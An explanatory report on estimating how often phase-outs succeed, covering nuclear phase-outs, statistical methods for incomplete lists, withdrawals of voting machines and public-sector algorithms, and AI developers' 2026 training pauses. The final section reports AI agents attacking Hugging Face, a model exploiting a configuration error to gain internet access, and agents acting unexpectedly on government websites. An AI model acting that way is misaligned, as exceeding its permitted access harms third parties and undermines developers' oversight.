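The next table shows the completed share under three sets of rules. The broad set includes all eleven attempts. The binding set includes only attempts that had an end date, a nuclear share of at least 10 per cent, and the backing of a law, treaty or parliamentary vote, which leaves Sweden, Germany, Belgium, Lithuania and Taiwan. The twenty-year set includes only the six attempts that began by September 2006, and counts an attempt as completed only if the country finished within twenty years. The last column also requires the government to have had no official plan to return to nuclear power on the closing date, which rules out Italy and Taiwan.

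| Rules | Attempts | Completed | Completed, with no plan to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad | 11 | 4 (36%) | 2 (18%) |
| Binding | 5 | 3 (60%) | 2 (40%) |
| Twenty-year | 6 | 2 (33%) | 1 (17%) |

The same history therefore gives rates from 17 to 60 per cent, each based on rules that a careful researcher could defend. Leaving the two unfinished attempts out of the broad set would give 44 per cent. The next section examines that choice.

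The binding set has the highest rate partly because it excludes the weakest commitments. Japan and South Korea had announced policies that a new government could drop without changing a law. Legislation may help, but five cases can't establish that, and governments may pass laws mainly where a phase-out already has wide support. Legislation also didn't prevent a reversal in Belgium, where parliament repealed the phase-out after 22 years.

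A single rule can change whether a country counts as a success. Germany is a success in the broad and binding sets but a failure in the twenty-year set, because its phase-out took 23 years. If the count began in 2011, when Germany set its final date, the phase-out would have taken twelve years and met the twenty-year limit.

Requiring a phase-out to last until the closing date sets a stricter test for older phase-outs, which have to last longer. Italy went 36 years without nuclear power before parliament passed the new law, while Taiwan's government changed course within a year, yet both drop out of the last column. It would be more informative to report how long each completed phase-out lasted, or whether it was still in force after a fixed period such as ten years. Italy's would meet the ten-year standard, but it is too soon to assess Taiwan's.

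The right rate depends on the question. Someone who wants to know how often governments carry out an announced phase-out needs the broad set. Someone advising a parliament on whether to legislate should look at the binding set, and someone worried about relapse needs the last column. If the question doesn't point to one rate, the researcher should publish them all.

These figures cover one technology and very few attempts, so recoding a single country moves the broad rate by 9 percentage points and the binding rate by 20. Nuclear power is also unusual in ways that could bias the rate in either direction. A government has only a few large plants to close and can easily check that they have stopped, which makes a phase-out easier to complete. But reactors produce electricity with very little carbon dioxide, so concern about the climate has given governments a reason to keep them that does not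 apply to coal or leaded petrol.

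## Calculating a success rate from an incomplete list

The nuclear list includes two attempts whose outcome nobody knows yet. It probably omits some plans that governments soon dropped, and several of its decisions followed the same accident. Most lists of phase-outs, even careful ones, will have similar faults. Statisticians in medicine, ecology and economics have developed remedies for each fault. The worked examples below use invented numbers so readers can check every step.

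### Attempts still under way

Suppose governments have made 20 attempts. They have completed 6, repealed 4 and are still working on 10. A researcher who leaves out the unfinished attempts will report that 6 out of 10, or 60 per cent, succeeded. That is correct for the settled attempts, but it describes all 20 only if the unfinished ones go on to succeed just as often.

The settled attempts may well not be representative of all attempts, because they are the ones that ended soonest. A parliament can repeal a phase-out law in an afternoon, while replacing a fleet of power stations takes decades, so the settled attempts may include too many repeals. But if governments finish the easy phase-outs quickly and struggle with the hard ones, the settled attempts will include too many successes.

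The researcher can avoid guessing by calculating the lowest and highest possible success rates, as with UNEP's plastic bag measures. The final rate will be 30 per cent (6 out of 20) if none of the ten unfinished attempts succeeds, and 80 per cent (16 out of 20) if they all do. Economists call these limits worst-case bounds because, as *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) explains, they require no assumptions about the missing outcomes.

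The bounds are 50 percentage points apart because half of the outcomes are missing. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) shows that the gap always equals the missing share, so a bigger sample doesn't narrow it. With 200 attempts in the same proportions, the final rate could still be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent. For the nuclear list, where only two of eleven attempts are unfinished, the range is 36 to 55 per cent.

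A time limit narrows the range of possible success rates. If 3 of the 10 unfinished attempts have already passed a twenty-year limit, they count as failures, and the highest possible rate drops from 80 to 65 per cent.

Assumptions can narrow the range further, but the stronger they are, the less credible the conclusion. Manski calls this the "Law of Decreasing Credibility." Suppose that half of the 20 attempts began before 2005.

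| Invented attempts | Completed | Repealed | Under way | Possible rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began before 2005 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 50% to 70% |
| Began later | 1 | 1 | 8 | 10% to 90% |
| All | 6 | 4 | 10 | 30% to 80% |

If older and newer attempts have the same underlying chance of success, that chance must be between 50 and 70 per cent to fit both groups. This calculation ignores luck, which matters with so few cases. The assumption of equal chances fails if governments tackled the easiest technologies first, and in that case the wider range still applies.

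Some statisticians have found worst-case bounds too wide to be useful. William Cochran helped propose a similarly cautious treatment of unanswered surveys in 1954, but he had lost faith in it by 1977 for this reason. A range of 30 to 80 per cent is wide, but it still rules out claims that phase-outs nearly always succeed or hardly ever do, which people often base on hand-picked lists.

### Repeals and the passage of time

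The bounds don't use the dates of the attempts. Medical statisticians, who follow some patients for much longer than others, have developed methods that do. The next invented example has ten attempts.

| Years after the decision | What happened | Attempts still being followed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Governments repealed 2 | 8 |
| 10 | Governments completed 2 | 6 |
| 15 | The data ended for 2 that were still under way | 4 |
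| 20 | Governments completed 2 | 2 |

The two attempts last observed at year 15 are censored, meaning they were still under way when the data ended. Researchers usually handle censored cases with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each completion, they calculate the share of the attempts being followed that remains incomplete, and then multiply these shares together.

Suppose the researcher also treats the two repealed attempts as censored, as if she had lost track of them. At year 10 she is following eight attempts and two finish, which leaves 75 per cent incomplete. At year 20 she is following four and two finish, which leaves 50 per cent. Multiplying 0.75 by 0.5 gives 37.5 per cent still incomplete, so she reports that 62.5 per cent were completed by year 20.

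That figure is impossible because governments would have completed only six of the ten attempts even if both attempts last observed at year 15 had finished in time. The mistake is to treat repealed attempts as if they would be completed at the same rate as the remaining ones, which counts completions that will never happen.

The cumulative incidence method avoids this by treating repeal as a competing outcome. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* (Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues, 2004) describes the method in two steps. The researcher first calculates the share of attempts that have had neither outcome just before each event. She then multiplies that share by the fraction of attempts still being followed that reach the outcome of interest at that time, and adds up the results.

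| Year | Share with neither outcome just before | Fraction reaching an outcome | Added to completed | Added to repealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 2 of 10 repealed | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 80% | 2 of 8 completed | 20% | 0 |
| 20 | 60% | 2 of 4 completed | 30% | 0 |

By year 20, governments have completed 50 per cent of the attempts and repealed 20 per cent, and the other 30 per cent are still under way. The researcher followed four attempts beyond year 15, and half of them finished by year 20. If the two attempts that the researcher lost track of did equally well, one of them finished too. Together with the two completed earlier, that makes five completions out of ten.

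Dropping the two censored attempts would also give 50 per cent, because governments completed four of the other eight, but the match is a coincidence. The same method would put the repealed share at 25 per cent, when governments are known to have repealed two of the ten, or 20 per cent.

Satagopan and colleagues compared the two methods on real data. Among 755 people with Fanconi anaemia, an inherited disease that often leads to blood cancer, 120 developed blood cancer and 199 died without it. Treating those deaths as censored put the chance of blood cancer by age 40 at 47.8 per cent, while the cumulative incidence method gave 31.8 per cent. Among 305 women treated for breast cancer, only 25 died of other causes, and the two estimates of breast cancer deaths within 15 years were 18.6 and 17.6 per cent. The choice of method therefore matters much more for phase-outs that governments repeal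 often and early than for those they rarely repeal.

*Modelling competing risks in nephrology research* describes the higher figure as the probability in an ideal world where the rival events do not exist. For phase-outs, that would be a world where no government could repeal one, so the figure might interest somebody drafting a law that is hard to undo. But even for that world, the figure is right only if the repealed phase-outs would otherwise have done as well as the rest. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes this kind of independence as untestable, and it seems unlikely here, since governments probably repeal the phase-outs that are going badly.

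Cumulative incidence assumes that the censored attempts would go on much like the others. This is reasonable if the data ended at year 15 because the study closed on a fixed date, but not if a ministry stopped publishing figures once progress had stalled. In that case, the researcher should return to the worst-case bounds of 40 to 60 per cent. The method also counts only the first outcome of each attempt, so Italy's nuclear phase-out would still count as completed after the law preparing a return to nuclear power.

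### Attempts missing from the list

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, letting them go and then making a second catch. If few of the fish in the second catch are marked, the lake must hold many that they haven't caught. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) notes that researchers have also used this method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many faults a piece of software has and how many academic articles exist on a topic.

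For phase-outs, two independently compiled lists can take the place of the two catches. One researcher might search statute books and another newspaper archives. The estimate is then

total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both lists

In this invented example, the researchers apply the formula separately to successes and failures.

| | List A | List B | On both | Found altogether | Estimated total |
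|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 24 | 20 | 16 | 28 | 30 |
| Failures | 16 | 10 | 2 | 24 | 80 |

List A contains 16 of the 20 successes on list B, or 80 per cent. If it also contains 80 per cent of all successes, then its 24 successes are out of a total of 30. But list A contains only 2 of the 10 failures on list B, so its 16 failures may be a fifth of all failures, in which case there were 80 failures in total.

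The lists together contain 28 successes and 24 failures, a success rate of 54 per cent. The estimated totals are 30 successes out of 110 cases, a rate of 27 per cent. The lists include 93 per cent of the estimated successes but 30 per cent of the estimated failures, so successes were about three times as likely as failures to be listed. This ratio is a/b in the selection formula, and it can't be calculated from a single list.

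The formula depends on several conditions, which *Generating contingency tables with fixed marginal probabilities and dependence structures* (2023) sets out for population counts. For phase-outs, these conditions require both researchers to look for the same kind of attempt over the same period, and to recognise an attempt that appears on both lists under different names. At least one list must give every attempt the same chance of appearing. An attempt's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other.

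### Why an overlap of two is fragile

The estimate of 80 failures rests on two cases that happen to be on both lists. The next table shows how the results change if the overlap is slightly different. Its last two columns use a formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman, which reduces the bias in small samples:

total = (list A + 1) × (list B + 1) / (both + 1) − 1

| Failures on both lists | Total failures, simple formula | Success rate | Total failures, Chapman's formula | Success rate |
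|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 16% | 93 | 24% |
| 2 | 80 | 27% | 61 | 33% |
| 3 | 53 | 36% | 46 | 40% |
| 4 | 40 | 43% | 36 | 45% |

Adding or removing one case changes the simple estimate of the success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points. A researcher could easily miscount by one. For example, one list might record a "coal exit" and the other an "energy transition act" without anyone noticing that they refer to the same decision. Missing a match like this always inflates the estimated total.

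Chapman's formula also gives about 30 successes, because an overlap of 16 is large enough for the two formulas to agree. It gives about 61 failures, which raises the estimated success rate from 27 to 33 per cent. Chapman's formula is less erratic, but its estimate of failures is still based on two shared cases.

*Hepatitis A surveillance*, which compares two sources of disease reports, gives a formula for the uncertainty:

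95% range = total ± 1.96 × √[(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − both)(B − both) / ((both + 1)² × (both + 2))]

For the invented failures, this gives 61 plus or minus 47, or 14 to about 109. The lists already contain 24 failures, so the lower limit must be raised to 24. With 30 successes, the success rate could be from about 22 to 55 per cent. The upper end is close to the uncorrected 54 per cent, so these lists suggest that failures are missing but don't prove it.

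### Lists that share the famous cases

The formula also assumes that the lists are independent. Two researchers who consult the same books, or each other, will find many of the same attempts. The large overlap makes their lists look nearly complete, so the formula underestimates the total. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* describes this bias and the opposite one, which occurs when a case on one list is less likely to be on the other. For phase-outs, the formula could overestimate the total if, for example, one researcher covered Europe and the other mainly Asia.

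Fame can produce the same underestimate even if the researchers never consult each other. Suppose there are 80 failed phase-outs, 20 famous and 60 obscure, and each researcher independently finds half of the famous ones and a tenth of the obscure ones.

| Invented failures | True number | On each list | Expected on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Obscure | 60 | 6 | 0.6 | 60 |
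| All together | 80 | 16 | 5.6 | 46 |

The formula gives 46 instead of 80 when applied to all the failures at once, but it gives the right totals when applied to the two groups separately. Splitting the cases into more uniform groups is a standard remedy, but it is difficult here. Somebody has to decide which failures are famous. The two lists also share an average of only 0.6 obscure failures, so they will often share none, and the simple formula then requires dividing by zero.

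Real event records show the same pattern. *No News Is Good News* (Hendrix and Salehyan, 2015) compares Associated Press and Agence France-Presse reports on social conflict in Africa. It estimates that the two agencies captured about 76 per cent of events, and finds that both were more likely to report large or deadly events. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (Zens and Sigman, 2026) estimates that between 2,200 and 2,591 deadly incidents took place from 2014 to 2025, compared with 1,562 on record. Larger incidents were more likely to be recorded.

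Zens and Sigman created separate lists from one database by sorting the sources it cited into four groups: international organisations, governments, charities and the media. A researcher with a single catalogue of phase-outs could do the same. But the compilers of a catalogue may stop looking once they have one good source, so the absence of a newspaper reference doesn't prove that no newspaper covered the attempt. Zens and Sigman acknowledge this weakness in their own data. They also had to allow for journalists repeating government press releases, which means the groups aren't independent.

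A researcher who suspects dependence can calculate how much it would matter. Sun, Van Baelen and colleagues (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, did this when estimating how many people inject drugs in Brussels. They measured dependence by an odds ratio. A ratio of 1 means that the lists are independent, and a ratio of 2 means that being on one list doubles the odds of being on the other. For two lists,

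number on neither list = odds ratio × (only on A × only on B) / number on both

In the invented example, 14 failures are only on list A, 8 are only on list B, and 2 are on both. If the lists are independent, another 56 failures are missing from both, which brings the total number of failures to 80 again. The next table applies the same odds ratio to successes and failures.

| Odds ratio | Total successes | Total failures | Success rate |
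|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29 | 52 | 36% |
| 1 | 30 | 80 | 27% |
| 2 | 32 | 136 | 19% |
| 3 | 34 | 192 | 15% |

If the researcher believes the lists share famous cases but doubts the odds ratio exceeds 3, she can report a success rate of 15 to 27 per cent, a range that does not yet account for chance.

Researchers can't work out the right odds ratio from the two lists, because they can't count the attempts that are on neither. A third list allows some checks on how the other two are related, but it does not remove the problem. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield, 2021) stresses that models can fit the recorded cases identically and yet give arbitrarily different totals. Every estimate needs an untestable assumption about how the recorded cases relate to the missing ones. The paper concludes that researchers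 who can't justify such an assumption for their data should not produce an estimate.

### Countries that follow one treaty

Even a complete list of settled attempts can make a success rate look too certain. If ten countries join a treaty that gives them all the same deadline, funding and substitute, their results are partly one result repeated ten times. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem, after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. *Parasites and politics* recalls his point that customs derived from a common source are duplicate copies of the original.

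In another invented example, 50 countries attempt a phase-out and 30 complete it, a success rate of 60 per cent. They belong to five treaties with ten members each. How much the 50 results are worth depends on how similar the outcomes are within a treaty. On a scale from 0, where members are no more alike than any other countries, to 1, where they always share the same outcome,

effective number of cases = countries / (1 + (members per treaty − 1) × similarity)

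| Similarity within a treaty | Effective number of cases | 95% range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 0.2 | 18 | 38% to 79% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 30% to 84% |
| 1 | 5 | 23% to 88% |

The rate stays at 60 per cent throughout, but the range more than doubles in width. The ranges come from Wilson's method, a standard method for proportions. In the bottom row, three treaties succeeded everywhere and two succeeded nowhere, so the evidence amounts to three successes in five trials. With only five treaties, a researcher can't measure the similarity precisely and should show results for several values of it.

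When groups of linked cases differ in size, counting each group once can also change the success rate. Suppose one treaty led 30 countries to complete a phase-out, while ten other countries each tried alone and two succeeded. Counting countries gives a success rate of 32 out of 40, or 80 per cent, while counting the treaty as a single case gives 3 out of 11, or 27 per cent. The higher figure is the share of countries that finished, but the lower one is a better guide to whether a new, separate effort would succeed. The UN-led campaign against leaded petrol raises the same issue.

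A simple check is to pick one case at random from each group, recalculate the rate and compare it with the rate for all cases. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017* did this with patients who had whooping cough recorded more than once. If the two rates are close, repeated cases are not distorting the result much. In the example of 30 treaty members and ten other countries, the rate would be 27 per cent with one case from each group and 80 per cent with all cases.

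Links between countries are an even bigger problem for claims about why phase-outs succeed. *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations* (Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson, 2023) simulated data on 236 nations in which two characteristics had no causal connection but neighbouring countries resembled each other. Where the resemblance was strong, an ordinary analysis found a false connection in up to 77 per cent of trials, instead of the expected 5 per cent. The paper also reanalysed 12 published findings, and half were compatible with no connection after allowing for geography and shared culture. A finding that richer countries complete more phase-outs, for example, could merely reflect a few successful treaties among rich neighbours.

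Cases can also be linked without a treaty. Vinichenko and colleagues count some countries several times in their coal study, and some of the ten-year periods overlap. The seven larger declines that they trace to falling demand in the former Soviet Union are closer to one economic collapse than to seven separate examples of fuel decline.

### When to report a range

A single rate is reasonable if few attempts are unfinished, the lists overlap heavily and the cases are mostly independent. For instance, if only 4 of 200 attempts were unfinished, the worst-case bounds would be 2 percentage points apart. A range is appropriate when believable assumptions lead to noticeably different rates and there isn't enough evidence to choose between them.

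These faults often occur together, and their effects can add up. The invented lists gave an estimated 30 successes and 80 failures. If another 40 attempts are under way, the final success rate must lie between 20 per cent (30 out of 150) and 47 per cent (70 out of 150). If the odds ratio between the lists could be as high as 2, there may be 32 successes and 136 failures, which lowers the bottom of the range to 15 per cent. The researcher should report a range of 15 to 47 per cent and say that chance could widen it further. The calculation gives no reason to treat the midpoint, 31 per cent, as the best estimate.

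A researcher may be unable to give even a range for the success rate if some attempts appear on no list. She can calculate worst-case bounds for unfinished attempts because she knows how many there are, but nobody knows how many attempts are unlisted. Without a defensible assumption about the lists, the success rate could be almost anything. In that case, she can report only how many successes and failures she found, and should not present the share that succeeded as the success rate of all attempts.

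Manski blames the preference for exact figures on a scientific community that rewards strong findings and a public that wants simple answers. But people can often decide without an exact figure. For example, a city might have to choose whether to keep a fuel depot in case a national phase-out of petrol cars fails. Keeping the depot costs 10 million euros. Closing it costs nothing if the phase-out succeeds, but rebuilding it after a failure costs 25 million. Closing is cheaper on average only if the chance of success is above 60 per cent. The whole range of 15 to 47 per cent is below that, so the city should keep the depot.

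If the success rate could be anywhere from 30 to 80 per cent, the best choice depends on the true rate. Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose worst possible shortfall from the best choice is smallest. At 80 per cent, closing the depot costs 5 million on average, which is 5 million less than keeping it. At 30 per cent, closing costs 17.5 million on average, which is 7.5 million more than keeping it. Keeping the depot has the smaller worst shortfall, so under this rule the city should keep it.

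## Attempts to take tasks back from automated systems

Voting machines, fraud-detection algorithms and chatbots do work that people used to do, so withdrawing them is closer to reversing delegation to AI than giving up a refrigerant gas is, even though many of these systems follow fixed rules and are barely AI. The relevant details of each case are how long the system had been in use, whether people could still do the work, and whether another automated system replaced it, since a city that swaps one algorithm for another has not taken the task back.

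### Voting machines

The clearest example is the Netherlands, which abandoned electronic voting. By 2006 about 90 per cent of Dutch voters used electronic machines, which many municipalities had relied on for more than a decade. That October, campaigners showed on television that they could secretly replace a machine's software. The government withdrew its approval of the machines in 2007 and decided in 2008 to return to paper ballots, which poll workers count by hand. Software still helped add up the local totals.

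The German and Irish retreats from voting machines were easier because most poll workers in both countries had never stopped counting paper ballots. About 2 million Germans, roughly 4 per cent of voters, voted by machine in the 2005 federal election. In March 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court ruled this unconstitutional because ordinary citizens could not check the count without specialist knowledge, but it did not forbid voting machines in principle. Ireland tried its machines in a few constituencies in 2002, dropped a plan to use them nationwide in 2004 and announced in 2009 that it would scrap them. It had spent more than 50 million euros on them but had never depended on them, so its case is closer to restraint than to reversal.

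The Dutch government later considered bringing electronic voting back to polling booths. ACE Project's *Country experiences with electronic voting* (2013), a discussion among election specialists, records that a committee set up by the interior minister was investigating whether this was possible. But the *ICTs in Elections Database* of International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, still listed the Netherlands and Germany as not using electronic voting in 2025.

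Other countries kept their voting machines. Brazil has used them since 1996, and ACE Project's *Brazil (voting machines)* attributes their wide acceptance to faster counting and protection against fraud. Brazil's machines originally produced a paper trail, but the country dropped it because of printing problems. India, Belgium and the United States also vote electronically in at least some elections.

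Two organisations have counted both the countries that use electronic voting and those that stopped. The National Democratic Institute, an American non-profit, published the older count in its guide *Electronic Voting and Counting Around the World*. International IDEA's *Use of E-Voting Around the World* (2023) reports 34 countries that use electronic voting and 11 that have abandoned it, for a total of 45 that have tried it.

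| Count | Have used it | Still using it | Stopped | Share that stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDI | 31 | 20 | 11 | 35% |
| International IDEA, 2023 | 45 | 34 | 11 | 24% |

NDI counts only voting machines, while International IDEA also counts internet voting, so the lower share in the newer count doesn't prove that countries have become less willing to abandon electronic voting. Some of the countries that stopped had used it very little. International IDEA reports that Nepal, for example, used electronic voting in one constituency in 2008 and in by-elections in 2014 and 2015.

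Neither percentage is a success rate, because most of the countries still using electronic voting may never have decided to give it up.

International IDEA's database still shows 34 users of electronic voting, but the countries in that total have changed. It now lists Namibia, Ecuador and Pakistan, all users in the 2023 summary, as non-users, so other countries must have replaced them. Some entries are also old, such as the American one, which dates from 2018.

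Many countries that use electronic voting have kept another way to vote. International IDEA records electronic voting as available to all voters in only one of the seven European countries that use it. The other six presumably still have people who know how to run a paper count.

### Cancelled public-sector algorithms

Governments also use automated systems to detect benefit fraud, predict crime and assess whether children are at risk. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022), a Data Justice Lab study, identified 61 such systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Of these, 33 were in North America, 21 in Europe and seven in Australia and New Zealand.

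Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that had gone into regular use. Authorities stopped three systems during development and nine after a pilot, and the other 18 cases were bans or moratoriums that the study classes as pre-emptive. About half the cases are therefore closer to restraint than to a phase-out, though the line is hard to draw. Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces may have tried face recognition through outside suppliers before their city banned it.

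Officials' doubts about whether a system worked contributed to 31 cancellations, criticism or protest from civil society to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. Several of these factors often contributed to the same cancellation. The researchers found cases by asking experts and searching media reports, government documents and websites, so they were more likely to find cancellations that somebody had publicised. A disappointing system that a department quietly switched off is probably not in the collection.

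The study also counts ten legal challenges. Eight succeeded, one was still undecided, and in the other the government stopped the system before a court reviewed it. Because every system in the collection had been paused or cancelled, the study could not include a lawsuit that failed and left an algorithm running, so these figures do not show how often such lawsuits succeed.

Some systems lasted for years after their faults were known. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud ran from 2013 to 2015 and wrongly accused thousands of people, some of whom went bankrupt or lost their homes. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, which sent benefit recipients thousands of incorrect debt notices, ran for nearly four years despite critical reviews and press coverage. The Dutch government stopped using a fraud-detection system that dated from 2014 only in 2020, after a court found that it violated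 human rights.

### Campaigns that failed

A collection that contains only cancellations can't give a success rate, because it leaves out the attempts that failed. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examines 40 campaigns, including unsuccessful ones, against algorithms that critics considered harmful. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms by the time of the study, and the other 16 were still in use, including one that allocates cash assistance in Jordan.

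That is 60 per cent, but Johnson and colleagues wanted to understand how campaigns unfold and did not intend their cases as a representative sample. They started with cases they knew, searched incident databases and consulted experts. They then chose 40 that covered different fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding cases once they found no new themes.

The true rate of abandonment is probably lower. Johnson and colleagues found that organisations were much more likely to act when criticism was highly visible. Campaigns that attracted little attention would also have left too little documentation to be included in the study. The study counts an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organisation dropped it, which raises the figure further. PredPol, software that predicts where crime will occur, counts as abandoned although dozens of American cities still had contracts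 for it after others had cancelled theirs.

The definitions also differ, because an attempt, as counted here, begins with an official decision, while a campaign seeks one. Where officials refused to act, no attempt is counted. The 60 per cent is therefore more a measure of how often pressure produces a decision than of how often decisions hold.

Consumer products such as chatbots tended to be abandoned quickly, because users knew the algorithm was there and could object to it. Algorithms that officials used on people who might not know about them took longer to be abandoned. Oregon's pilot for screening child-welfare calls had run for four years when officials decided to drop it, two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Abandonment took much longer when it required a court case, often several years. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose care budgets an algorithm had cut spent 2,000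 hours on their case.

Newer collections have the same problem as the list of cancellations. Ruth and Meyers (2026), in *Tech Futures*, introduce the AI Resist List, which gathers examples of people opposing or reshaping AI around the world. The list is meant to inspire people and give them hope, so its compilers have little reason to look for failed efforts.

### Whether registers could supply the denominator

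A public register of automated systems would show how many are in use. When Redden and colleagues wrote, Amsterdam, Helsinki and New York produced registers, France was preparing one, and in November 2021 Britain had launched a standard for describing government algorithms. Most of the public bodies in their study published nothing similar.

A register is useful here only if it keeps entries for withdrawn systems, with dates and reasons. If officials delete an entry when they switch a system off, the register lists only the systems still in use. Researchers can recover some deleted entries by comparing old copies of the register, but they will miss any system that officials introduced and withdrew between two copies.

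Even a perfect register would not be enough to calculate how often attempts to withdraw systems succeed. Suppose a register lists 400 systems, and officials decide to withdraw 25 of them but withdraw only 20. They have withdrawn 5 per cent of all systems but completed 80 per cent of their attempts. A writer could quote the first figure to argue that automation is hard to reverse, or the second to argue that it is easy. To calculate the success rate, a researcher would have to find the 25 decisions in council minutes, court rulings and ministerial statements, as in the search for nuclear phase-outs.

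### What did the work afterwards

Michigan stopped its automated fraud assessments in 2015, and in 2017 the state legislature passed a law requiring officials to assess fraud manually. In 2020, British exam boards withdrew grades that an algorithm had assigned and used teachers' assessments instead. The switch was unusually easy because the teachers had already made those assessments and knew their pupils.

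Other organisations had nobody ready to take the work back. The National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, dismissed its helpline staff shortly before activists reported that its chatbot, Tessa, gave harmful advice. It withdrew the chatbot but had already lost the people who answered calls. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials hurried to find another process, such as training human assessors. Johnson and colleagues call this a "domino effect", because changing one part of a bureaucracy means changing the parts that depend on it.

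An abandoned algorithm can also come back under another name. One month after the Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. In 2023 the police-technology company SoundThinking acquired some of Geolitica's technology, and SoundThinking still maintained versions of the predictive software when Johnson and colleagues wrote. A researcher who counted only police forces would record the withdrawal in Los Angeles but miss that the software was still on the market.

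Sometimes the replacement is openly a newer version of the same system. Independent researchers found flaws in Epic's widely used model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, and Epic then overhauled it and released a second version. Johnson and colleagues classify this as a repair. The task is still automated, though the new model may well be better for patients.

The next table gives the answers for six withdrawals. Where a system was used only in some places, the third column refers to those places.

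| System | Time in use | Could people still do the work? | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch voting machines | More than ten years | Yes | Paper ballots, with software for totals |
| German voting machines | About ten years | Yes, and most areas had never stopped | Paper ballots |
| Irish voting machines | Trials in 2002 | Yes | Paper ballots |
| Michigan fraud assessments | About two years | Yes | Human assessment |
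| British exam grades | A few days | Yes, teachers had already assessed pupils | Teachers' assessments |
| PredPol in Los Angeles | 2009 to 2020 | Probably, since police still planned patrols | Other policing methods; the software stayed on sale |

Only the Dutch machines and PredPol had clearly been in use for more than ten years across most of the organisation or country concerned. The table therefore contains little evidence about tasks that people have not done for a generation.

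Withdrawing a system doesn't undo what it has already done. In most of the cases that Johnson and colleagues studied, organisations did not reconsider past decisions after abandoning an algorithm. They did not reopen closed child-welfare investigations or look again at rejected job applications. The British exam boards and Idaho were exceptions. In Idaho, a legal settlement restored people's original care budgets.

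### Bans that governments relaxed

Redden and colleagues identified 13 American cities that had banned face recognition. Some of these bans did not last. New Orleans banned police use in December 2020, after the police had used the technology through outside agencies, but in July 2022 the city council allowed police to request searches again when investigating violent crimes. Virginia similarly began requiring local police to get specific approval from the legislature to use face recognition in July 2021, but a law that took effect a year later let them use it under set conditions.

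In both places the police could still identify suspects by their older methods, and the bans failed for political reasons, including concern about crime. These two reversals are weak evidence about bans in general, because reversals are memorable for the same reason that successful phase-outs are. A fair estimate of how often bans are reversed would require the later history of all 13 city bans.

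In January 2023, about five weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, New York City's education department blocked it on public school devices and networks. Individual schools could still ask for access, and pupils could use the chatbot at home. The department lifted the block in May.

A coder could record the school ban as repealed, but ChatGPT had hardly entered classrooms when the ban began. Teachers still taught and pupils still wrote essays without ChatGPT, so the department was trying to keep a new technology out. The episode is evidence about restraint under pressure from a popular product. It doesn't show what would happen if a school system tried to withdraw AI after using it for several years to plan lessons and mark work.

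### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

AI developers halted some of their own work several times in 2026. OpenAI's first halt followed a July attack by its AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in August that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI's later post *Path to Astra* says the large run restarted on 28 August.

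In the wider September pause, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after one of them exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*, a Norwegian news report, instead links the decision to the disclosure, hours earlier, that OpenAI's agents had acted in unexpected ways on American government websites. It adds that OpenAI expects to need more pauses as the technology develops. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

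Anthropic's first pause was partial. Its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, described halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and that Anthropic may extend the delay if safety work has not progressed enough by January.

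| Pause | What stopped | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning, for two weeks; the largest run for longer | Over |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | Ended on 1 October |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments | Training paused for several weeks |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Still in force |

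These measures paused training or testing but did not return delegated work to people. The September pause came closest, because OpenAI also suspended internal use of its frontier models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that both training and internal use resumed after 11 days. Staff had to manage without those models during the pause, but a short interruption is very different from deciding that people should do the work from then on.

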